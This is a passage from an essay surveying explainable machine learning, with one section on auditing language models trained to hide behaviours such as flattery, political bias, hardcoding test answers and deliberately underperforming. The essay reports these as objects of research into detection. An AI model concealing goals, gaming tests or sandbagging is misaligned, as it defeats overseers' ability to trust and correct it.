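The main difficulty for this approach is that an explanation may be perfectly faithful to the model but false of the phenomenon. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan attributes this to "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to represent. She thinks this limits understanding more than opacity does. Her example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which simulated residents move if too few of their neighbours are like them. We can learn from it without knowing how it was programmed, but we need evidence about how people choose where to live. Deep Patient predicts well, but Sullivan thinks it gives us limited understanding because nobody has established whether it tracks causes.

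Zednik and Boelsen reply that link uncertainty is a kind of opacity, because it means not knowing the reasons for a model's predictions. They argue that tools such as SHAP can reduce it. They are partly right, since SHAP could show that Deep Patient relies on age, but the evidence that age matters to diabetes would have to come from medicine.

Räz and Beisbart object that a close link to the evidence is not enough for explanation. AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, was trained on about 170,000 known structures. Biologists have learned a great deal from it about which shapes proteins have, but not why proteins fold into those shapes.

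Oh and Jin give the most general argument. They use three cases to show that a more reliable model and a more faithful explanation would not close the gap between the model and the phenomenon.

In the easiest case, ordinary testing reveals the fault. DeGrave and colleagues (2021) studied networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays and found that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the image. The positive and negative images came from different sources, which marked them differently. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, so this explanation was faithful to the networks' behavior. When tested on X-rays from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

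Now suppose that sick patients lie differently from healthy ones in every hospital that researchers can test. A model that detects posture and a model that detects disease would make the same predictions on every available image, and collecting more images would not help researchers tell them apart. An image of a sick patient lying like a healthy one would help, but to get one, researchers would have to position a patient that way on purpose or find a ward that positions everyone alike, and they would need to suspect already that the model was detecting posture.

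Finally, even a model that is right about every possible input and uses no spurious feature may not work the way the phenomenon does. One calculator might multiply by repeated addition and another by looking up products in a stored table. Both would always be right, but faithful explanations of them would describe different processes. A scientist who had only one of the calculators and its explanation could not tell whether the phenomenon worked the same way.

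Oh and Jin argue that designing a model that can represent only the right causal structure does not avoid the problem, because the designer has then assumed the structure rather than discovered it through the model. Any finer detail that the design leaves open raises the same problem.

Oh and Jin's argument shows that reliability and faithfulness cannot guarantee a claim about how a phenomenon works, but they may still be evidence for one. Scientists often accept evidence that could also turn up if their hypothesis were false, as long as it would then be less likely. If reliable models in some field usually share the structure of what they predict, a model's reliability would be some evidence of how the phenomenon works. But we would first need to know that about the field, and Oh and Jin say that such knowledge has to come from outside the model. Boge and Mosig also hold that the missing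 support has to come from elsewhere, as did Oh in an earlier defence of post-hoc explanation.

### Extracting causes from predictive models

Some researchers have tried to extract causal explanations directly from predictive models. *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning* (Buijsman, 2023) describes a method for finding a small set of equations that behaves like part of a large network. Researchers propose the equations, match their variables to parts of the network, then change a variable and check whether the network responds as the equations predict. Wu and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to determine whether a price fell within a given range. Equations with at most two intermediate variables matched Alpaca's behaviour in 85 per cent of test cases.

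Such equations look like a causal theory, and if the model predicts the climate, their variables may be physical quantities such as carbon dioxide and sea ice. Buijsman warns that they describe dependencies inside the model, and the model can be wrong about the world. Equations extracted from the pneumonia models would still imply that asthma protects patients. Equations from a climate model that violates the conservation of energy would violate it too. Adding the missing inputs may help, but he thinks it cannot fully solve the problem, because a predictive model does not represent how its inputs affect one another. He regards the extracted equations as a starting point for experiments.

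He is more optimistic about machine learning designed for causal questions. A method called double machine learning uses two equations, shown here in a simple form:

y = θT + g(X) + error
T = m(X) + error

Here y is the outcome, T is the possible cause and X is everything else that affects them. One model predicts y from X and another predicts T from X. Researchers subtract each prediction from the actual value and use the differences to estimate θ, the effect of T on y.

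In the earlier example, ships have more accidents because they sail in crowded waters. Suppose that 12 in every 100 ships have an accident in crowded waters and 4 in every 100 elsewhere, whatever their length. If 80 per cent of long ships and 20 per cent of short ones sail in crowded waters, long ships will have 10.4 accidents per 100 and short ships 5.6. An ordinary predictive model without data on waters will use length to predict accidents. Double machine learning first removes the variation in length and accidents that the waters predict, and then estimates that length has no effect. But someone must first record where the ships sail and decide that this affects the comparison. The method would not correct for accidents that captains of short ships fail to report, because the accident data would then be wrong.

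Cao and colleagues (2022) used this approach to study oil spills. They started from a diagram of possible causes and estimated that chemical dispersants help oil break down by making microbes more numerous and productive. The dispersants' effect was negative in water with little salt and positive in saltier water. Machine learning can also propose the diagram, but less dependably. One method found a true causal arrow in 54 of 100 runs, drew it backwards in 35 runs, and included one false arrow in 95 runs.

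### From an explanation to new antibiotics

Explanations guided laboratory work in one search for new antibiotics. Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, measured how 39,312 compounds affected the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and human cells. They trained neural networks on the results and used the networks to score 12,076,365 compounds. They then took the compounds predicted to kill the bacteria and spare human cells, and searched each molecule for the part that accounted for its high score. Compounds that shared such a part formed a possible new class of antibiotic.

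The researchers then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Those that worked against the bacterium came disproportionately from the classes the explanations had suggested. One class was effective against MRSA, a strain of the bacterium that resists many antibiotics, and reduced the number of bacteria in infected mice. This study is much closer to what Boge and Mosig ask for than the caffeine example, because the explanations came before the experiments and the predictions could have failed.

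The explanations identified which part of a molecule to look for, but not how the compounds killed bacteria. Separate experiments suggested that they disrupt the electrochemical gradient across the bacterial membrane, which bacteria need to produce energy.

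## Whether explanations made afterwards are accurate enough to find a model's faults

In the antibiotics study, laboratory tests would have exposed a misleading explanation. Someone searching a model for faults may have no comparable check, so the accuracy of the explanation matters more. Errors affect all four positions. If an explanation misdescribes the model, the shipowner receives a misleading letter, an inspector consulted during development objects to something the model does not do, and a scientist wastes experiments. The more common such errors are, the stronger Rudin's case for readable models.

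### The horse classifier

Defenders of post-hoc explanation often cite a fault described by Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They compared two programs that name objects in photographs, a deep neural network and an older kind of model called a Fisher vector classifier. Both recognised horses very accurately on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used to compare such programs.

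The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to see what each model relied on. This method works backwards from the model's output, dividing each unit's share of the output among the units that fed into it, until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the output, and a heatmap displays them. Unlike LIME, the method needs access to the model's internals.

The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. The other model's highlighted the lower left corner of the photograph, where a small line of text credited the source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed. Accuracy scores could not reveal the problem, because the test pictures had the tags too. Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, which greatly weakened the other model's decision but barely changed the network's. When they pasted a tag onto a picture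 of a Ferrari, the other model changed its answer from car to horse.

Researchers call this a "Clever Hans" fault, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was really picking up cues from his questioners' faces.

Nobody can study thousands of heatmaps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program, SpRAy, that sorts similar heatmaps into groups. For horses it found four groups: one for horses with riders, one for hurdles and other riding equipment, and two for source tags, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network. The developers had padded the edges of pictures to make them square, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from the plain blue padding. The researchers had missed this when they looked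 through heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object earlier.

These successes came under favourable conditions. The tag was visible, stayed in one corner and appeared in the pictures the researchers examined. They also had a second model for comparison. The heatmap only raised a suspicion, which they confirmed by editing the pictures.

### Heatmaps that ignore the model

A heatmap can look convincing even if it hardly depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A network with random weights recognises nothing, so its heatmaps should change completely. Second, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

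Plain gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in each pixel, passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps looked much the same after the later layers were randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training.

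In *When Explanations Lie* (2020), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found that most methods of this family, including versions of the one that exposed the horse tags, ignore the later layers. Binder and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the horse study, replied in 2023 that the first check is itself unreliable. They showed that a heatmap of meaningless noise can easily pass it. They also pointed out that strong signals from the earlier layers survive when the later layers become random, so even an accurate heatmap need not change completely. Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that a method is accurate, and failing it is a reason for suspicion but does not prove a fault.

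### Planted faults that the user does not suspect

We cannot learn from the horse study how often explanations reveal faults, because nobody knows how many faults it missed. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) dealt with this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting the faults themselves. They added a spurious feature, such as a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, to the training pictures of one class. In one task, a network had to judge bone age from hand X-rays, and every X-ray of a child before puberty had the tag.

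They then confirmed the fault by adding the feature to pictures that a model had put in other classes and counting how often the model switched to the class with the planted feature. They called a model faulty if it switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and sound if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time for every feature and class.

The heatmaps were fairly good if the user knew about the tag and looked at a tagged picture. The researchers measured how similar each heatmap was to a perfect one, with 1 meaning identical. On the hand X-rays, three methods scored between 0.65 and 0.67, and guided backpropagation scored 0.81. But all four also highlighted the tag for models that did not use it, with scores between 0.46 and 0.61. Guided backpropagation again scored highest, perhaps because it outlines anything conspicuous. No method reliably revealed the blur.

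Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps that faulty and sound models produced for untagged pictures, to imitate a user who had never seen the tag. They concluded that the methods gave no warning of the fault. But three of the methods scored below 0.4, which on the researchers' own scale means that the heatmaps were only weakly similar, so the scores are harder to interpret than this conclusion suggests. The conclusion is still plausible, because a user has no sound copy of the model for comparison and a heatmap of an untagged picture cannot highlight the tag.

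They also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model that identified dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some learned in advance which spurious features the model might use. One group saw heatmaps, a second saw how much the model relied on named concepts, a third saw the training pictures that most influenced it, and a fourth saw only its predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

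| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty model. Heatmaps and concepts made people more doubtful, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3, but a rating of 3 would not necessarily stop anyone from using the model. Only people who had both the warning and the list of concepts rejected it.

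*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenged this way of measuring the problem and found that explanations often contain a good deal of information about a model's reliance on a spurious feature, but in a form people cannot see. The aeroplane padding fits this finding, because a program that compared many heatmaps found what people had missed. Better software might therefore solve part of the problem.

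### Disagreement between methods

A developer who tries two explanation methods may get two different answers. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues measured how often six methods, including LIME and SHAP, disagreed on models for tables, text and images. Their simplest measure is the share of the most important inputs that two explanations have in common. If one explanation lists length, age and crew turnover and another lists length, age and engine power, the overlap is two out of three. Stricter measures also require the inputs to be in the same order, or the explanations to agree on whether each input raised or lowered the output. The methods often disagreed, and the data scientists in the study often chose between them by improvised rules of thumb.

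Two explanations can disagree and both be correct. In the ship formula, 2L + 3A + 4LA, a short ship with past anomalies scores 3. If the baseline is a short ship with a clean record, the Shapley values are 0 for length and 3 for anomalies. If the baseline is the fleet average of 3.5, the values are −2.5 for length and 2 for anomalies, so length has the largest influence. Both explanations are exact, but a developer looking for a fault might ignore length after seeing the first and investigate it first after seeing the second.

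### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on what anyone can learn from some feature attributions. The proof assumes that the attribution method is complete, meaning that the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. It also assumes that the method is linear, meaning that if one model is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of theirs. SHAP meets both conditions, but plain gradients and LIME generally do not. Finally, the proof assumes that the model could have any of a fairly wide range of shapes, as a neural network can.

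Under these assumptions, the shares can be no better than random guessing for answering questions such as whether a small increase in an input would raise the model's output, or whether the model relies on a spurious feature.

To see why, suppose a model scores ships by age alone, giving 0 to a new ship and 5 to a 20-year-old one. If the new ship is the baseline, the share for age has to be 5, because the shares must add up to the difference between the two scores. But at 20 years the score might still be rising, have levelled off, or be falling from a peak at 15. The share is 5 in every case, so the owner can't learn from it how another year would change the score. She could find out by having the model score the same ship at 21.

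This worst-case result shows that no rule for reading the shares is safe for every model in the range, but it does not establish how often the shares mislead people about the models that developers actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then, if possible, querying the model about it directly, which for many questions about faults means running a test.

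### Planted faults in language models

Researchers have since planted faults in language models to test whether tools that read or alter the numbers inside the network can find them. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), is probably the largest comparison of such tools with simple questioning. The researchers trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit it. In each attempt, another language model acted as the auditor and made ten guesses about the behaviour. The attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

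The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The most successful tool, also behavioural, raised the rate to 58.0 per cent by having a helper model write many varied texts for the target to continue. Tools that looked inside the model did less well. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features with written labels, gave little benefit overall. A tool that altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest lowered the rate to 22.3 per cent. The altered models often reported faults they did not have, which misled the auditor.

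How much the tools helped depended heavily on the training method. On one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, tools that worked on the models' internals raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind added more than 2.1 percentage points.

A tool can be accurate and still have a low success rate. One target cheated at programming by writing the tests' expected answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues also describe two contests from 2025 in which human teams were the auditors. In one, three of four teams discovered a hidden objective. In the other, questioning the models was not enough to identify those deliberately underperforming.

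In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) set a narrower task with an exact answer. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. The auditor saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the models gave no explanations of their own, the auditor was right 75.0 per cent of the time from the examples alone. A method related to gradients raised this to 79.7 per cent, while sparse autoencoders and most of the other tools made almost no difference.

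The same method was much better at identifying which facts the rule used. It scored 78.4 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed facts and wrongly included ones, compared with 61.6 for the examples alone. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the other tools did badly because their outputs mostly reflected which facts were present in the question, and hardly depended on whether the model had used them. A heatmap that highlights a tag the model ignores has the same weakness.

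Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave concepts active inside it that are unrelated to the conversation, and an auditor can look for those. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied odd behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, a model wrongly stated the range of numbers that a short piece of code would produce. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

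Karvonen and colleagues asked another language model to predict whether changes of this kind would alter the behaviour. The model did no better with any of three tools for reading the network's internal activity than with the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. For one tool, a judge found an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that altered the behaviour. The researchers tested only tools that read internal activity, so other ways of studying a network might do better.

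### Replacing explanation with testing

Some critics conclude that people should test models instead of explaining them. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want an explanation for some further purpose, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying their reliance on a model. If they can achieve that purpose more directly, they do not need the explanation. For example, a bank could check for discrimination by comparing its model's decisions for different groups.

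In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam apply a similar argument to medicine. They think current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, and they recommend thorough validation, including on data from outside the hospitals that supplied the training data. Ghassemi also co-wrote, with many others, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, which proposes that experts certify systems by checking their predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. But that paper accepts that explanation tools are useful for debugging and mainly objects to using explanations to win users' trust, so it gives developers little reason to stop using them to look for faults.

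In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict death or disability after a stroke and planted one fault in each of 24 copies, such as reversing the effect of a known risk factor. A language model that could only query the copies had to describe each one and list its problems. It found the planted fault in 69 of 72 attempts, while a short testing program written for the purpose found all 24 faults.

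The language model's descriptions were accurate, explaining about 98 per cent of the variation in the models' outputs, but they typically had 128 terms, too many for a doctor to take in. The language model also reported many problems besides the planted fault. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60 per cent failed the test they had fixed beforehand. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, and 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something that was not there. On copies with no planted fault, the language model reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 attempts. The planted fault was nearly always first on the list, but a hospital would still have to work out which reports mattered.

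The usual reply to the critics is that tests catch only the faults someone thought to test for. Liu and Yang's program supports this reply, because they knew the three kinds of planted fault. The language model's instructions also named those three kinds, so the study doesn't show whether either would find an unexpected kind of fault. The pneumonia models are a better example, because tests on patients given the usual care would not have exposed the asthma rule.

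The reply is only partly right about testing. Testing a model on sufficiently different cases can reveal a fault that nobody suspected, as when the Covid-19 networks did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals. Such a test does not identify the cause of the fault, but an explanation may then help to find it.

It also assumes that explanations are good at revealing unsuspected faults, the task at which Adebayo and colleagues found them weakest. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a language model's odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English question in Russian because of badly translated training data. A language model could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone, but someone had already noticed those behaviours. The aeroplane padding is stronger evidence for the reply, because nobody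 suspected the fault until software sorted the heatmaps.

### What would settle the question

A fair trial would use faults that arose in ordinary training, since planted ones may be unusually large or leave traces. Organisers would give the same models to two sets of teams with equal time and access. One set would only run tests, and the other could also use explanations. Neither would know which models were faulty or what kinds of fault to expect. Some models should have no known serious fault, so that the organisers could count false alarms.

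Nobody has a complete list of natural faults, so the organisers could collect every fault that any team reported and check each one by changing the inputs, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag and the Ferrari. They could then follow the models in use to see what both sets of teams had missed. If the teams with explanations found more confirmed faults for the same effort, testing could not fully replace explanation. Otherwise, developers would do better to spend the time on more varied tests. The results may well differ between a tag in the corner of a picture and a blur across the whole background, so the organisers should report each kind of fault separately.

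## What developers do with explanations, and whether their models improve

An explanation that exposes a fault helps only if a developer reads it and can act on it. In two interview studies, published in 2019 and 2020, people in companies said they mostly used explanations to check their own models and to persuade colleagues, and seldom passed them on to the public.

### Who reads the explanations

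For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. They hoped the tools would show them why a model did badly on certain inputs and which inputs they could drop. The other thirty or so described how their organisations had already used explanations. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice in the field.

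In this second group, feature attributions were the most popular kind of explanation, and Shapley values the most popular kind of attribution. The engineers who built the models were the most common readers, followed by domain experts such as loan officers. They mostly used explanations to check a model before releasing it. Organisations said they didn't show explanations to the public because an expert had to vet them first, they might display spurious correlations, and some could reveal private training data. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and kept picking out a few very unusual drivers.

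One organisation, which helped banks explain their credit models, worked much as the pipeline view describes. Data scientists trained a model until it was accurate enough, and the organisation then produced Shapley values for it. But the explanations went next to the bank's risk analysts, who checked before launch that the model relied on the inputs a person would use. Loan applicants did not see the explanations, although the organisation hoped they eventually would.

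The analysts check whether an explanation is plausible, but an implausible one may mean that the tool is wrong, the model is wrong, or the experts have missed something. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally treated the experts' judgement as the truth. A team that did this in the pancreas study might have dismissed the fat cells as a mistake.

Another organisation used heatmaps to examine networks that analysed drivers' faces. Its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. To limit such problems, its engineers trained a separate network for each sign of drowsiness, such as yawning or closed eyes, and combined the results in a simple model that showed how much each sign contributed to the result. As at CibNav, concern about what a model had learned affected the model's design. Bhatt and colleagues do not report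 whether the new design was more accurate.

### Before there is a model

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 people at 20 companies for an average of 52 minutes each. They divided the people on a project into builders, who make the model; consumers, who use its output; and "breakers", who look for problems in it. Breakers include domain experts, product managers and auditors, and they don't need to know much about machine learning.

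The interviewees said they worked on interpretability when planning, building and using a model. One said that choosing the inputs was the first step towards an interpretable model, "even though we don't have any model yet". In banking, data scientists asked business analysts which facts about a customer ought to matter. Some also worked with auditors to write a document explaining each input and why using it would not break the law.

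Once they had a model, builders tested it on cases the breakers had chosen, looked at which inputs mattered most, and compared it with other models. A doctor working on a model of patients' risk of death said his team gave feedback at meetings about every three weeks. Another interviewee said that talking to experts had sometimes revealed wrongly coded inputs. After release, builders also had to trace errors that might come from the surrounding software rather than the model.

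This looks much more like CibNav than the pipeline. But Hong and colleagues use "interpretability" so broadly that it covers almost any discussion of a model's inputs. They also recruited people who had dealt with interpretability or had to communicate a model's results, and found them through acquaintances. The interviews therefore show that explanation and development can be closely connected in practice, but not how often they are.

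Both studies rely on what people said about their own work, and neither measured whether the models improved. They also predate the wide use of large language models, and most of their examples involve tables or images.

### Misreading the tools

Developers can misread explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197 to see how well explanation tools helped them find common problems with models. According to Hong and colleagues' summary of the study, data scientists often misused the tools and trusted their output too much.

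The two tools were SHAP and the generalized additive model from the software package that CibNav's developers used. Even a readable model therefore does not prevent careless readers from making mistakes. Rich Caruana, who favours readable models, co-wrote the study, so the finding is not simply an attack by opponents of the approach.

The people Hong and colleagues interviewed seemed more cautious. Many were uneasy about LIME and SHAP, and one complained that LIME gave him very different results each time he ran it. This is compatible with the findings on overtrust, because someone may know that a method is unreliable in general and still believe a particular chart it produces, especially if the chart agrees with what he expected.

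### Explanations that justify and explanations that question

Many of the builders Hong and colleagues interviewed also used explanations to persuade others to trust a model, and they said this often came before other uses. An explanation chosen to persuade a risk officer may be a poor guide for an engineer looking for mistakes.

Biecek and Samek (2024) argue in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* that researchers should separate explanations that help users trust, accept or challenge a decision, which they call "BLUE XAI", from those that help developers explore and debug a model, which they call "RED XAI". The colours come from computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it to find weaknesses. BLUE explanations should be simple, while RED ones should be faithful and give the developer something to act on, even if only a specialist can follow them.

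Biecek and Samek think researchers have neglected RED methods, partly because reviewers expect every new method to come with a study of ordinary users. Such a study is of little use for evaluating a tool that only engineers will see. But engineers are users too, and the findings of Kaur and colleagues give reason to doubt that technical training is enough for them to understand a tool. Biecek and Samek themselves say that a method should bring its readers a measurable benefit.

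The division is similar to Pégny's distinction between scientific and pedagogical explanation, which depends on how much technical knowledge the reader has, but the division also depends on what the explanation is for. All four combinations of reader and purpose occur.

| Purpose | Reader with technical training | Reader without it |
|---|---|---|
| To question the model | An engineer finds that a cheek detector looks at the mouth | A ship inspector objects to the weight on length |
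| To justify the model | A data scientist shows Shapley values to a bank's model auditor | An official writes to a shipowner |

The inspector doesn't fit easily into Biecek and Samek's categories, because they describe the audience for RED explanations as people with a high level of technical knowledge. They accept that some uses will not fit their two categories, and suggest "purple" for methods that serve both developers and users. But a company that built its debugging tools only for engineers would leave out people like the inspector.

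Biecek and Samek also use their distinction to answer Rudin. They say that her criticism applies to BLUE explanations, which can make a bad model look respectable, and that developers should examine any model used for high-stakes decisions. This is a fair answer to part of her argument, because an engineer, unlike a judge, can check a misleading explanation by changing the input it mentions and seeing what happens. It does not answer her claim that developers could often have built an equally accurate model that people can read. They would reply that readable models need examining too, since even ten parameters can make a model hard to analyse.

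### Penalising the wrong reasons

Suppose a developer has found that a model relies on something it should ignore. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, propose a way to train the model again with this knowledge. Training adjusts a model's weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. They use

loss = −Σₙₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂[Σₖ log ŷₙₖ]/∂xₙⱼ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

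where n runs over the training cases, k over the possible answers, j over the inputs and i over the model's weights.

The first term rewards correct answers. For case n, the model gives answer k a probability of ŷₙₖ, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. A case adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives it a probability of 0.1.

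The second term penalises wrong reasons. An expert sets Aₙⱼ to 1 if input j should not affect case n, and to 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how sensitive the model's log probabilities are to a small change in that input, which is close to what a plain gradient heatmap shows. Squaring the derivative makes the penalty apply whether the input raises or lowers the log probabilities. If no expert has set any Aₙⱼ to 1, the term is zero.

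The third term keeps the weights θ small, a common precaution against fitting noise in the training data. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

For example, a logistic regression model might give length a weight of 2. For a ship with a predicted accident probability of 0.9, the derivative for length is 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.9) = −1.6. If an inspector has marked length as irrelevant, the penalty for this ship adds (−1.6)²λ₁ = 2.56λ₁ to the loss. A model that gave length a weight of 1 and used other inputs to reach the same prediction would add only 0.64λ₁, so training favours models that depend less on length.

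A developer could delete the length column from a table of ships. Deletion works less well for photographs, because the same pixel may show a misleading label in one and a horse's leg in another. The penalty can treat that pixel differently in each photograph.

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on pictures of handwritten digits. They put a small grey square in a corner of each picture, and its shade depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network that classified 96 per cent of ordinary test digits correctly got only 55 per cent of these right, because it had learned to rely on the squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant and trained the network with the penalty, its accuracy returned to the ordinary level.

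Choosing λ₁ is difficult. Developers normally try several values and keep the one that does best on held-back data, but those data usually contain the same misleading clue, so this method would favour a small penalty. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal in size. In their tests, a value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a far larger one left the model no more accurate than random guessing.

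Marking the inputs also takes work. In an experiment with small coloured pictures, the network could learn either of two rules, and the researchers had to mark about 1,000 pictures, or 5 per cent of the data, to make it switch from one rule to the other. When every training batch included some marked pictures, 50 were enough.

If nobody knows which inputs to mark, they suggest training a model, marking the inputs it relied on most, and training another that must rely on others. Repeating this gives an expert several accurate models to choose from, much as Rudin's Rashomon set would. On the digits, the second model already recovered the ordinary accuracy. Some later models relied on the squares again, so an expert would still have to examine each one.

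The penalty would not have helped much at CibNav. The inspectors only wanted length to count for less, but A can only mark an input as irrelevant. It also cannot add an input that nobody has recorded, such as crew turnover.

### The sugar beet experiment

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues used a version of this penalty on a fault they had not planted. They wanted a network to recognise Cercospora leaf spot, a serious disease of sugar beet. They cut small discs from healthy and infected leaves, placed them on agar, a nutrient jelly, and photographed them with a camera that records many wavelengths, including some invisible to people.

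The network reached a balanced accuracy of 99 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on healthy leaves and on infected ones, so guessing gives 50 per cent. This was suspiciously high, because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. The researchers made heatmaps and sorted them into groups, as Lapuschkin and colleagues had done for horse photographs. For infected leaves, the network used the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the agar reflected light differently under healthy and infected leaves.

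A plant biologist decided that the background was never a good reason for a diagnosis. The researchers therefore marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant and retrained the network with a penalty for relying on those areas. They applied the penalty to the network's last layer of image features instead of to the pixels. The new heatmaps stayed on the leaf and often highlighted the spots.

These heatmaps are weak evidence of success, because training had directly reduced the sensitivity they display. A better test is to change the background and see whether the predictions hold. The researchers had no photographs without the misleading agar, so they replaced the background in the test pictures with a uniform average of either the backgrounds or the whole pictures.

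| Background of the test pictures | Ordinary network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Original agar | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the backgrounds | 81% | 87% |
| Average of whole pictures | 50% | 82% |

The ordinary network did no better than guessing on the second replacement background, while the retrained one still classified most leaves correctly. This is good evidence that the penalty reduced the network's dependence on the agar. The background still affected the retrained network, because its accuracy would otherwise have stayed near 95 per cent. Artificial backgrounds may cause errors that real ones would not, so we don't know how well the retrained network would classify leaves in a field.

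The same method worked less well on ordinary colour photographs. Accuracy fell from 89 to 87 per cent, and the network still relied partly on the background at every penalty setting the researchers tried. They suggest that colour photographs contain less information about the disease, so the network had less to use in place of the background.

### Changing the data, the training or the finished model

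Developers can act on an explanation in several ways besides adding a penalty to the loss. *Beyond Explaining* (Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2022) reviews methods that use explanations to improve models. According to *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024), it sorts these methods by what the developer changes, such as the data, the loss, the gradients used to adjust the weights during training, or the model itself.

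Changes to the data may be the easiest to understand. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) mentions finding mislabelled examples by looking for disagreement between explanations. It also describes how developers can change the model by using explanations to find units that respond to irrelevant concepts, then removing those units. An additive model allows a more direct change, since a doctor could redraw the asthma term in the pneumonia model without retraining.

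Weber and colleagues note that people seldom use explanation tools for anything beyond visualisation. This fits the interviews Bhatt and colleagues report, in which engineers looked at explanations as a check and then decided for themselves what to do. In their own experiments, Weber and colleagues found that explanations could improve a model's reasoning and its performance on new data. But they warn that success depends on the model, the data and the explanation method, among other things, so an approach that worked on sugar beet may not work in a hospital.

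### What the corrections depend on

All these methods need someone to recognise the fault. Ross and colleagues knew where the grey squares were because they had put them there. The sugar beet team had a biologist who could say that agar is not a symptom. She would have found it much harder to judge whether the network was right to rely on one part of the leaf more than another. Schramowski and colleagues admit that even experts do not always know the right reasons, and that their method assumes explanations are faithful to the model. If a heatmap highlights something the model ignores, an expert who marks it as wrong will be correcting a fault that does not exist.

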